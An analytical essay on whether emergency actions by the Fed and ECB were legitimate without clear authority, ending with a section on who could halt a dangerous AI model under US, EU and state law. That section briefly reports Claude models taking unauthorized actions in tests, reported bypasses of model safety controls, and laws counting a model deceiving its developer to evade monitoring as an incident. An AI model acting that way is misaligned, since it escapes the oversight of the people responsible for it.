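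| Pandemic programme | March 2020 | €750 billion, later €1,850 billion | None on economic policy | About €1,700 billion |
| Transmission Protection Instrument | July 2022 | None set in advance | Four criteria that the ECB assesses | None in its first three years |

The purpose of the purchases changed. OMT was meant to calm panics, while the 2015 programme was meant to raise inflation and so covered nearly all euro states, roughly in proportion to their shares in the ECB. The pandemic programme had both aims, so the ECB could favour whichever country was under most pressure. The ECB raised the programme's limit from €750 billion to €1,350 billion in June 2020 and to €1,850 billion that December.

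In 2022 the ECB had the opposite problem, with inflation above 8 per cent. As investors prepared for higher interest rates, Italy's ten-year borrowing costs rose to about 2.5 percentage points above Germany's. In July the bank raised interest rates for the first time in 11 years and, on the same day, announced the Transmission Protection Instrument, under which it can buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs rise more than its circumstances justify.

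The new instrument relies on Draghi's legal argument from 2012 but no longer requires a state to apply to the ESM, a condition that gave elected governments a veto. National parliaments therefore do not vote. The Governing Council considers whether the state follows EU budget rules, avoids severe economic imbalances, has sustainable debts and pursues sound policies. These criteria are an "input" into its decision, so the Council can weigh them as it sees fit.

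This change has a practical justification. A government may refuse to apply to the ESM because the application would humiliate it at home, and a panic could spread while it hesitates. A country hit by another country's panic also may not need reforms. But the parliamentary vote was the ECB's best answer to Weidmann's objection in 2012. In 2022 the bank gave itself a similar power without that safeguard and met much less resistance.

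### Ratchet and rollback

In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen describes two possible outcomes for an emergency power. It can become a normal part of the institution's authority, which he calls a ratchet, or opponents can force the institution to give it up or accept new limits, which he calls a rollback. He argues that the outcome depends largely on a public contest over whether the power was necessary and proportionate. If its defenders win, other actors stop resisting and the law adjusts to accommodate the power.

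The ECB is one of his examples of a ratchet. The EU Court approved OMT, governments wanted it, and each later programme could cite the ones before it. His theory covers international organisations, but it also helps explain what happened to the Fed, whose defenders lost the argument over its rescues. By 2010 both parties were attacking bailouts, and Congress withdrew the Fed's power to rescue single firms.

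Persuasion is only part of the explanation, because the Fed's opponents needed much less support than the ECB's. Congress could limit the Fed with a simple majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Limiting the ECB's mandate would take a treaty change approved by every EU government, including those that benefited from the purchases, so it might have failed even if most Europeans had wanted it.

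The rollback at the Fed was only partial. Congress took away its power to lend to single firms, but lending to whole markets became normal and in 2020 spread to new kinds of borrower. The ECB stopped adding to its bond holdings in 2022 and has let them shrink, which shows that a central bank can reverse its purchases and still keep the power to make them again.

### The Federal Reserve in late 2026

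Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chairman, was one of the four governors who voted for the first loan to Bear Stearns. At his first appearance before Congress as chairman, he criticised past bailouts but did not rule out future intervention (Williams, 2026, *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*). A firm promise never to intervene would be hard to keep and could speed up a run, so his reluctance is understandable, but it leaves moral hazard in place.

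The Fed has also changed its advice to ordinary banks. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators urged banks to be ready to borrow at the discount window. Kirkel and Xiao (2026), in *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity*, report that new supervisory principles favour funding from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, over preparing to use the window. But the Fed is still interested in the window. Its vice chair, Philip Jefferson, devoted part of a September speech to modernising it (Jefferson (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on discount window modernization*).

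The larger dispute is over who controls the Board. President Trump, who wants lower interest rates, tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a president may not remove a Fed governor without cause. The same day it ended that protection for the heads of other independent agencies. Kathryn Judge said this left the Fed's independence less robust because it was now the only such body in Washington (Rugaber, 2026, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*).

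The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook would count as cause, and it left Trump free to try again if he gave her notice and a chance to respond. In October he set up a three-member committee, including his chief economic adviser, to consider removing her. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is due on 14 December. EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that she would consider attending if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to prepare.

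Most of the argument about Cook concerns interest rates, but it matters for emergency lending too. Since 2010 a programme under section 13(3) has needed the votes of the Fed's governors, whom the president cannot freely remove, as well as the approval of the Treasury Secretary, who can be dismissed at will, so each can stop the other from misusing the power. If a president could also dismiss governors at will, he would control both approvals and could press the Fed to open a programme for an industry he favoured, as long as at least five firms were eligible.

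## Whether good results can make unauthorized power legitimate

Both central banks deny that they exceeded their powers. Their defenders have another argument in case they did, which is that the rescues worked. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. The threat was grave and near.
2. Elected bodies could not or would not act in time.
3. The action worked, at a cost in proportion to the harm it prevented.
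4. It served interests that citizens share.
5. Results like these can make up for missing authorization.

If all five premises are true, the action was legitimate even though no law or treaty allowed it. A reader can accept the first four and still reject the conclusion, because only the fifth connects the action's success to a right to act.

### Who decides that there is an emergency

Bear Stearns and AIG were about to run out of cash, so the threat was plainly near. The danger to the euro grew over months, and assessing how grave it was took more judgement.

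Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, explains in *Politics of Last Resort* (2019) why the public should distrust such judgements. He describes emergency rule as a script in which leaders call a problem sudden and exceptional, then present their response as the only possible one. He argues that in the euro crisis, governments and EU institutions put financial stability first, which benefited private investors most, and kept other priorities out of public debate.

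White and Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, the theorist of ratchet and rollback, both contributed to the exchange *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021). They accept that the dangers are often real, but argue that even in a real emergency somebody has to choose what to protect first, as governments did in the pandemic when they weighed public health against the economy.

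This objection limits what the premise can prove without refuting it. A firm's accounts can show that it will run out of cash tomorrow, but not that its failure would be a catastrophe worth preventing at the public's risk.

### When elected bodies do not act

Having no time to ask the legislature for authority is a very different excuse from expecting it to refuse. Congress could not have passed a law during the night before the first loan to Bear Stearns, but it was able to act in the six months between that loan and Lehman's failure. In mid-July Paulson asked it for power to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and President Bush signed the law on 30 July. Paulson and Bernanke later maintained that Congress would never have granted broader powers before a visible collapse. They may well be right, but an official who relies on such a prediction is substituting her own guess about how Congress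 would vote for an actual vote.

A legislature that refuses to act has still made a decision. When the House first rejected the $700 billion bill, the Fed could have looked for a way to buy the assets itself, but that would have overruled Congress. If a legislature's refusal counts in favour of an official acting without it, she can treat every vote she loses as permission to go ahead.

In the euro crisis, governments held back partly because their voters wanted them to. The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, writing in the same exchange, cites a survey from early 2012 in which Germans opposed bailout payments to indebted euro countries by 61 per cent to 28. He thinks the German government went about as far as its average voter would accept. The ECB could go further because it faced no election, which helped the rescue succeed but is also what a democrat would object to.

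Creditor governments supported OMT. Koenig-Archibugi quotes Kreuder-Sonnen's suggestion that they may have wanted to avoid a political fight at home by passing part of the burden to an "apolitical" ECB. If so, elected politicians could have acted themselves but preferred that the ECB take responsibility.

The best reply is that voters outside Germany also had a stake. Koenig-Archibugi used surveys to estimate what EU citizens would have chosen as a single electorate. The most popular combination was financial help for the worst-hit countries and higher public spending, though it fell short of a majority. Europeans had no institution for choosing it, so in this sense elected bodies could not act for them. But the ECB did not carry out that choice either, since OMT offered help only to governments that accepted strict conditions, which usually meant spending less.

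### What a success can justify

Kreuder-Sonnen proposes a proportionality test, under which an emergency measure can be justified if its benefits outweigh its disadvantages, either because nothing else would have averted the harm or because it worked. Schmidt reports that Kreuder-Sonnen sees two difficulties with the test. Winners, losers and independent observers may reach different verdicts, and the test does not settle whether the institution may keep its new power afterwards.

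A rescue may also succeed because of only some of its parts, so its success does not justify all of them. AIG, for example, would have received the same cash if the Fed had not taken a stake in it, so the loan's success is not evidence that the Fed needed the shares. Similarly, calmer bond markets can help justify the ECB's promise to buy bonds without justifying everything it demanded of governments.

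Schmidt herself judges the actors separately. She concludes that the spending cuts euro governments imposed on one another fail the test, because southern economies stayed weak for years. She thinks the ECB's bond programmes pass, because saving the euro outweighs doubts about procedure. She does not approve of the bank's secret letters to governments, which she considers completely outside its mandate.

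According to Schmidt, White thinks no result can make up for the damage that emergency rule does to representation and accountability. Taken literally, this view would rule out even a few hours of irregular lending that prevented mass unemployment. White does not seem to go that far, since he and Kreuder-Sonnen acknowledge that even "the best-intentioned crisis managers" may feel compelled to use emergency measures.

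A more modest version of his view is harder to answer. An estimate of costs and benefits can include share prices and possible losses to taxpayers, but it leaves out what voters lose when an election no longer changes anything. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity and Its Collapse*, gives the example of Portugal's 2011 election, before which every party that might form the next government had to promise to carry out the rescue programme whatever the result.

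### Whose interests the rescue served

Output legitimacy comes from serving the common interest, so it is weakest where interests conflict. Scharpf argues that the ECB can claim only this kind of legitimacy. Because politicians can hardly correct its policy, its legitimacy depends on the belief that it serves the common good better than they would.

He doubts that it did so even before the crisis. The ECB followed its mandate throughout, setting one interest rate for very different economies. The rate was too high for Germany, which was in a slump from 2001 to 2005, and too low for countries such as Spain and Ireland, where cheap credit fed property bubbles.

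In *The democratic deficit and European Central Bank crisis monetary policies*, Högenauer and Howarth (2019) draw three conditions from earlier defences of the ECB: its mandate must be clear, its policies must not visibly redistribute money, and the public must not care much about those policies. The ECB was furthest from meeting them when it used emergency support to pressure elected governments.

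The ECB pressed Ireland and Greece to accept its terms through Emergency Liquidity Assistance (ELA). Under ELA, a national central bank lends to banks that have run out of collateral for ordinary ECB credit. The national central bank carries the risk, but the ECB's Governing Council can restrict the loans by a two-thirds vote if they interfere with the ECB's tasks. When a country's banks depend on ELA, cutting it off forces them to close, so the government can hardly refuse the ECB's terms.

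The ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to Ireland's finance minister, Brian Lenihan, on Friday 19 November 2010. The Irish Times' *Jean Claude Trichet letter to Brian Lenihan* gives the full text. The Governing Council would authorize more ELA only if the government committed itself in writing to four things:

- It would apply to the other euro governments for financial support.
- It would cut its deficit, reform the economy and restructure the banks, in agreement with the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund and the ECB.
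- It would provide the capital the banks needed, partly from its own cash reserves.
- It would guarantee repayment of the emergency loans.

Trichet wanted a swift response before markets opened the next week. Ireland applied that Sunday.

The ECB defends its actions in *Irish letters*, a set of questions and answers from November 2014. It maintains that it acted within its remit and applied the same rules as for every borrower, which require adequate collateral and a solvent bank. By November 2010 central bank lending to Irish banks had already reached about €140 billion, or 85 per cent of Ireland's GDP. This was around a quarter of all the ECB's lending, although Ireland's share of the ECB's capital was less than 1 per cent. The ECB blames the crisis mainly on Irish policy, including weak supervision and the government's 2008 guarantee of bank debts, which it had criticised at the time.

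The ECB (2014) also denied that the letter had "pushed" Ireland into the programme. The Irish Times' *Tone of Trichet letter made it clear ECB was calling shots* gives this some support. It describes the letter as the clearest threat seen to date but notes that Ireland was already heading for a bailout.

The defence is convincing for the capital and the guarantee, because any careful lender would want them. It is weaker for the budget cuts and economic reforms, since these help determine which Irish people pay for the crisis. The bank also preferred that Ireland repay the senior bondholders of the failed Anglo Irish Bank in full. In late 2011 it estimated that making them share the losses would save only €3 billion to €4 billion and might harm banks in Ireland and abroad. Irish voters had not seen the letter, and if the bank's fear was right, their taxes paid for stability that also benefited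 other countries.

In Italy the ECB's leverage came from bond purchases. Trichet and Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, sent Berlusconi a letter with their list of reforms on 5 August 2011, when Italy was paying more than 6 per cent to borrow. According to Jacobin's *Dear Prime Minister* (2018), the ECB had announced the day before that it would buy Irish and Portuguese bonds. The BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* reports that Trichet and Draghi asked Italy to cut its deficit to 1 per cent of GDP in 2012 and balance its budget in 2013, a year ahead of schedule, mainly by cutting spending. They also asked it to ratify all the measures by 30 September. The government issued a decree eight days after the letter arrived, and parliament passed a €60 billion package in September.

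The ECB always denied that it bought bonds in return for such cuts. The letter's text gives the denial some support. According to ForexLive (2011), Corriere della Sera, the newspaper that obtained the letter, found in it not even a "minimal signal" of purchases in exchange for reforms. In an interview the ECB published that September, Trichet defended the Italian measures on their merits, as decisive for the country's credibility with investors.

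But the ECB started buying Italian bonds within days of the letter, and two parties can understand a condition without writing it down. The denial also made the bank harder to hold to account, because nobody can question terms the bank says it never set. The ECB refused a request to release the letter, so Italians could read it only after Corriere published it on 29 September.

Italy's neighbours had a legitimate interest in its deficit because they would share any loss on its bonds. They had much less interest in whether Italy closed the deficit by cutting spending or raising taxes, a choice that parties normally contest in elections.

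In Greece the timing caused most of the controversy. The government had called a referendum for 5 July 2015 on the terms of a further rescue. On 28 June the European Central Bank's Governing Council refused to raise the limit on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) for Greek banks. Depositors were withdrawing money quickly, so the government closed the banks and restricted withdrawals and transfers. The banks were still closed when Greeks voted a week later.

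In its announcement, the ECB referred to the referendum and the coming end of Greece's rescue programme, and said its council was ready to reconsider. The case for the cap is that ELA is only for solvent banks with good collateral, and Greek banks' solvency depended on a state about to lose its funding. The cap was a middle course between lending more, which would have stretched the rules, and withdrawing existing credit, which would have destroyed the banks. No decision would have been neutral. A higher limit would have let the government bargain for longer, which might also have influenced the vote.

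This is a reasonable defence of the officials, who had no good option, but it does not show that the cap served a shared interest. Greece's finance minister had told his German counterpart that voters had elected his government to oppose further austerity. The German minister replied, "It is my mandate against yours." About 61 per cent of Greek voters then rejected the terms, and their government accepted similar ones just over a week later. Greece kept the euro, as most Greeks wanted, but that outcome cannot settle which country's voters should have prevailed.

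OMT fits the premise about shared interests much better than any of these cases. A panic that breaks up a currency harms people in every country that uses it, and the ECB stopped this one without spending anything. But its promise to governments came with conditions, and the three cases show how much can depend on such conditions.

### Why results come too late

An official has to decide before she knows whether her action will work. When Draghi spoke in London in July 2012, he could not know how bond yields would move over the next year. Scharpf finished his paper that same month, and judged that efforts to rescue the euro could no longer derive legitimacy from their results after failing for more than two years. Within weeks the panic was easing. If legitimacy depends on results, the judgment can change after the official acts, but she needs to know whether her action is legitimate when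 she decides.

Judging an emergency action by its expected results instead of its actual ones does not limit officials if they make the estimates themselves. Suppose an official estimates that a rescue has a 70 per cent chance of preventing a loss of €100 billion, and will otherwise waste €50 billion. The expected gain is €70 billion minus €15 billion, or €55 billion, so under this test she may go ahead. The test would authorize any official who is sincere and confident, including those who are wrong. The ECB also expected good results when it raised interest rates in 2011, shortly before a recession. The test can limit officials only if someone outside the institution challenges the estimate before the money is spent.

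Judging afterwards is also difficult, because the same result can follow from very different decisions. Imagine three officials who each lend $128 to the small bank from Diamond's example, against loans that turn out to be worth $200:

- One has had the loans examined and has good reason to expect repayment. Her decision is justified, and would have been even if the borrowers had unexpectedly failed.
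- Another lends without the colleague's approval that the rules require, although he is in the next room, because she has not slept for two days and the bank is about to close. She should have asked him. Her decision is wrong but excusable, since the pressure reduces her blame.
- The last has evidence that the loans are probably worth only $120, and lends because the bank's director is a friend. She is merely lucky.

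All three get their money back with the same profit, so to tell them apart an investigator needs to know what each knew and whom she consulted. This is why the GAO's complaint about missing records matters even though the Fed lost no money.

The first loan to Bear Stearns is probably between justified and excusable. The Fed had strong reasons to fear a wider panic, but it had never examined the collateral and had only hours to judge it. The ECB spent six weeks designing OMT and its council voted on it, so its decision is easier to defend given what officials knew at the time.

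An action can also be morally justified and still break the law. Bradley discusses the legal scholar Richard Fallon's proposal about presidents who act in extreme emergencies. If only the emergency can justify an act, Fallon would call it a "lesser legal evil" that is still a regrettable breach of the law. People can then approve of what an official did without pretending that she had the authority to do it.

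Good results are some evidence of good judgement. Suppose half of all officials are careful and succeed in 90 per cent of crises, while the rest are careless and succeed in 60 per cent. After one success, the chance that an official is careful rises from 50 to 60 per cent. After five independent successes, it is 88 per cent. Few central bankers face even two great crises, so the public can rarely learn much about their judgement from their records.

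### If the law hardly binds anyway

Some scholars think this discussion gives legal authorization too much importance. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law does little to restrain the executive in an emergency. Legislatures and courts defer to the executive because they have less information and act more slowly. They think politics restrains a president instead, above all the need to win elections and keep the public's trust.

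Much of what happened after 2008 fits this view. Courts ruled years after the rescues and undid none of them, and Congress voted for the $700 billion only after share prices had plunged. But the law still constrained the Fed, which has obeyed the clearest limits Congress set in 2010. In *The Bound Executive* (2021), the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg found that courts, legislatures and regional governments in many countries also restrained national leaders during the pandemic.

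The theory also fits presidents better than central bankers. Voters can punish a president for a bad rescue, but they cannot remove a Fed governor or a member of the ECB's council. If law is weak in emergencies and elections do not restrain these officials, there is more reason to worry about their power. Even if the theory were right about what restrains officials, it would not explain what gives them a right to act.

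*To the Edge* (2015), the political scientist Philip Wallach's book on the US response to the crisis, gives an account closer to the Fed's experience. Wallach argues that the need for legitimacy restrained officials more than the law did. Lawyers could usually find authority for what officials wanted to do, but officials still had to worry whether Congress and the public would accept it. This helps explain why hostility to bailouts after Bear Stearns may have mattered in the decision about Lehman, and why Bernanke insisted on going to Congress after the Fed lent to AIG.

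A constraint of this kind has an advantage over judging by results because it works before the decision, but officials can escape it by keeping quiet. Fear of the public's reaction did not stop the ECB from writing to Dublin and Rome, and secrecy delayed that reaction. Officials may also care most about the reactions of people who can hurt them quickly, such as investors and senior politicians. Taxpayers who carry the risk may not learn about it for years.

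### Conditions that officials can check in advance

In *Emergency Powers for Good*, the law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos argue that governments can sometimes legitimately use emergency powers to change public policy, even when the measure breaks the law. Their conditions, which they summarise in Just Security's *The EU Discovers Emergency Powers*, are a genuine emergency, broad consensus, protection for especially vulnerable groups and a time limit. These conditions do not depend on the measure's results. Chachko and Linos call a measure that meets them but has no legal basis "unlawful but justified".

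Few American measures pass Chachko and Linos's test. They reject President Biden's cancellation of student debt and President Trump's border wall. To find a measure that passes, they had to go back to President George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry, which the incoming president and the Democratic leaders of Congress supported. In Europe, they approve of the EU's pandemic recovery fund and of a plan, supported by 25 of the 27 member states, to borrow against the EU budget for Ukraine. They think borrowing against frozen Russian assets instead would have been hard to justify, partly because a sizeable minority of states objected.

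They do not apply the test to the central banks' actions described here. All three in the table responded to a genuine emergency, but they do less well on the other conditions:

| Action | Broad consensus | Protection of vulnerable groups | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed's emergency loans, 2008 | Treasury support, but no vote in Congress on the loans | No specific protection | Mostly short loans, and the facilities later closed |
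| OMT, 2012 | Support from governments, opposition from the Bundesbank | None, and the conditions could require spending cuts | None |
| Letter to Ireland, 2010 | None sought in public | None, and the letter required budget cuts | None on the ECB's influence |

A defender of the central banks could reply that preventing mass unemployment protects vulnerable people more than any special clause would. This is a strong argument for the Fed's loans and OMT, but it depends on the results, which officials cannot know in advance.

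Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, object in *Unlawful Actions for Good* that the test excuses presidents who abuse emergency powers as long as the purpose is "good". Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, answer that the test is restrictive and favours neither party. The cases support them, since prominent measures by presidents of both parties fail the test.

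Requiring consensus is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an emergency can create the consensus that justifies the measure. Chachko and Linos (2022), in *Ukraine and the Emergency Powers of International Institutions*, quote a European official on an energy proposal that people thought crazy in June and mainstream by August. They see such shifts as a sign that crises let governments fill real gaps in the EU's powers. But fear may also have made governments agree to what they would normally refuse. A time limit helps because it makes governments decide again when they are calmer.

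### Permission for one act or a lasting power

Schmidt's distinction between two phases of a crisis helps show when the argument from results stops applying. In the fast-burning phase, officials must decide quickly to avoid a disaster. In the slow-burning phase, the problem remains but no longer threatens immediate disaster, and leaders have time to reflect and change course. Elected bodies can then act, so an official can no longer say that she had to act without them.

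An exception can still survive into the slow phase. Monika Heupel, another contributor to the 2021 exchange, describes this happening at the UN Security Council. In 2004 the Council ordered every member state to pass laws that would keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, although many lawyers doubted that it could impose general laws. Most states soon stopped objecting. Their acquiescence left the Council with a reserve of emergency power that it could use again, though Heupel does not conclude that they accepted a general power to legislate, and the Council has legislated on only two other subjects.

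In the same exchange, the political theorist Markus Patberg considers how citizens might regain control of such powers. They could write rules in advance, bring a new power under democratic control after the crisis, or take it away. He is pessimistic about the EU because the last two options usually require a treaty change. A power that nobody can withdraw may become permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

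Good results can at most justify the act that produced them. The justification is strongest when outsiders could see the danger, elected bodies had no time to decide, and the official acted on good evidence and then openly told those bodies what she had done. Such an official deserves protection from punishment, and the legislature has good reason to ratify her decision. Her success does not entitle her to do the same again, because the next threat may be less serious, the legislature may have time to vote, and the action may harm different people.

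A lasting power needs authorization of its own, which Congress gave to some of the Fed's new practices in 2010 and refused to others.

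## Who could act in an AI emergency, and under what authority

The United States has no law written for an AI emergency. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model in December 2026 would have to use a statute written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department has already done once.

### An export order that switched off two models

On 12 June 2026 the department barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to two new ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

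The government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

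The likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Like the Fed's loans, the letter stretched an existing power, because it used authority over exports to impose what was in effect a domestic shutdown. The Act also exempts these decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had few grounds for a lawsuit.

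Export law would be a poor tool in many emergencies. The June order did not stop American employees from running the models or Anthropic from training new ones. If a model caused harm while running on its developer's own computers, banning foreign users would not address the danger.

Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But a company may find a request hard to refuse when the official making it can use export controls instead. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI delayed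 the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (ChinaTechNews, *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns*, 2026).

### General emergency powers

Other American emergency laws suit an AI emergency just as poorly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad, and the transactions must involve some foreign interest. The act could cover a model that a foreign state had stolen, but it fits much less well if an American company loses control of its own model in an American data centre. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities during a war or threat of war, but it is doubtful that a data centre counts as a communications facility.

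A president also cannot rely on an emergency alone for legal authority. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later because no statute had authorized the seizure. A president who seized an AI company's computers without a law authorizing it would risk the same result, though eight weeks might be long enough to end the danger.

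Britain has a general law that fits better, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the need is urgent, and existing law might be too slow. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including banning an activity or confiscating property. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. Unlike the 1928 Act on banknotes, this law defines an emergency, and the definition is broad enough to cover one that nobody foresaw. Its main weakness is that ministers could use it to shut down computers in Britain but not in other countries.

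### The EU's AI Office and the American states

The European Union has powers written specifically for AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office oversees the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds serious grounds for concern about a risk to the whole EU, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and the EU Court can review them.

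This is the clearest legal authority any of the candidates has, but the Act's drafters designed it for supervision, not for a crisis that lasts hours. A developer that ignored a request could keep its model running while the Commission prepared a fine. The Act also excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office would have a weak basis for stopping a training run, even one in Europe.

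American state AI laws mostly require developers to provide information. Those in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, a critical incident under the state laws can include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but its AI law does not let any official switch off a model.

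California's governor might be able to act under the California Emergency Services Act, which lets the governor commandeer private property during a declared state of emergency if the state pays for it. The legislature can end the emergency by resolution. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, but their data centres are spread over many states, and the governor's orders don't apply outside California.

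### Who could stop a model under the bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government direct power to stop dangerous models. The three main bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and none of the four is law. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

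| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what showing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | None, because a developer needs approval before it may release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government | The model is dangerous, but there are no binding federal standards to measure it against |
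| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | The risk is catastrophic and imminent |

Suppose tests suggest a 5 per cent chance that a model will help someone carry out a mass poisoning within a year. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could decide that 5 per cent was too high. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that a 5 per cent chance over a year was "imminent", although most people would not use the word that way.

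One argument for Anthropic's test is that a court would protect companies from arbitrary or political orders. The June order showed that officials can shut down a company's products without giving public reasons, and a president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will. But judges need evidence and time. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A halting order could instead take effect at once and go to a judge within days. Congress adopted a similar procedure in 2010 for winding up failing financial firms.

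The bills also differ in when the government could step in. Approval under the MONITOR Act comes before release, so on its own it would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. The original FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, included a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the AI policy newsletter Policy Gradients.

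Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. But the Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, so the Secretary could stop a model before the government had set standards for judging it. Congress would be creating this authorization gap deliberately, on the reasonable view that a vague power is better than none during those months.

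### Companies that stop themselves

A company needs no special authority to stop its own work, because it owns its models and a private firm may do whatever the law does not forbid. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted better security for its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and better alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay.

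Amodei presents this as the company's own decision. No law required Anthropic to consult a regulator before it stopped, and none requires it to prove to a regulator that it has met the higher standard before it starts again. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake, usually 2 per cent, can sue over that balance.

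Outsiders can still criticise the decision, and people disagree about how much it achieved. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both can be right, because one company may lose much of its lead in six weeks while its competitors continue. Lifland (2026), a member of the group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. One company can't bring about either.

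An earlier pause had followed actual incidents. In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorized actions during tests in which Anthropic had deliberately removed their normal cybersecurity safeguards. The company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. OpenAI also paused some training that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to review their incidents. Outsiders were therefore involved only after the incidents and at the companies' invitation.

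A company can also drop a rule it has set for itself. Anthropic once pledged to stop training if a model reached a certain level of capability and the company could not be sure it would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic replaced that pledge in February 2026 with more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in binding themselves while competitors pressed ahead. That reasoning is a strong argument for a law that binds every developer. It also means the public cannot count on a voluntary pause in the next emergency, when the company may lose more by stopping.

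### A discovery that two companies kept secret

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newest American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

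The companies told the US government first. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks, then urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography. After a briefing from the Americans, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

Withholding the methods is easy to defend. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and wait, often 90 days, before publishing so that users have time to install a fix. An algorithm built into millions of systems takes much longer to replace, and publishing an attack too early would help criminals and hostile states most.

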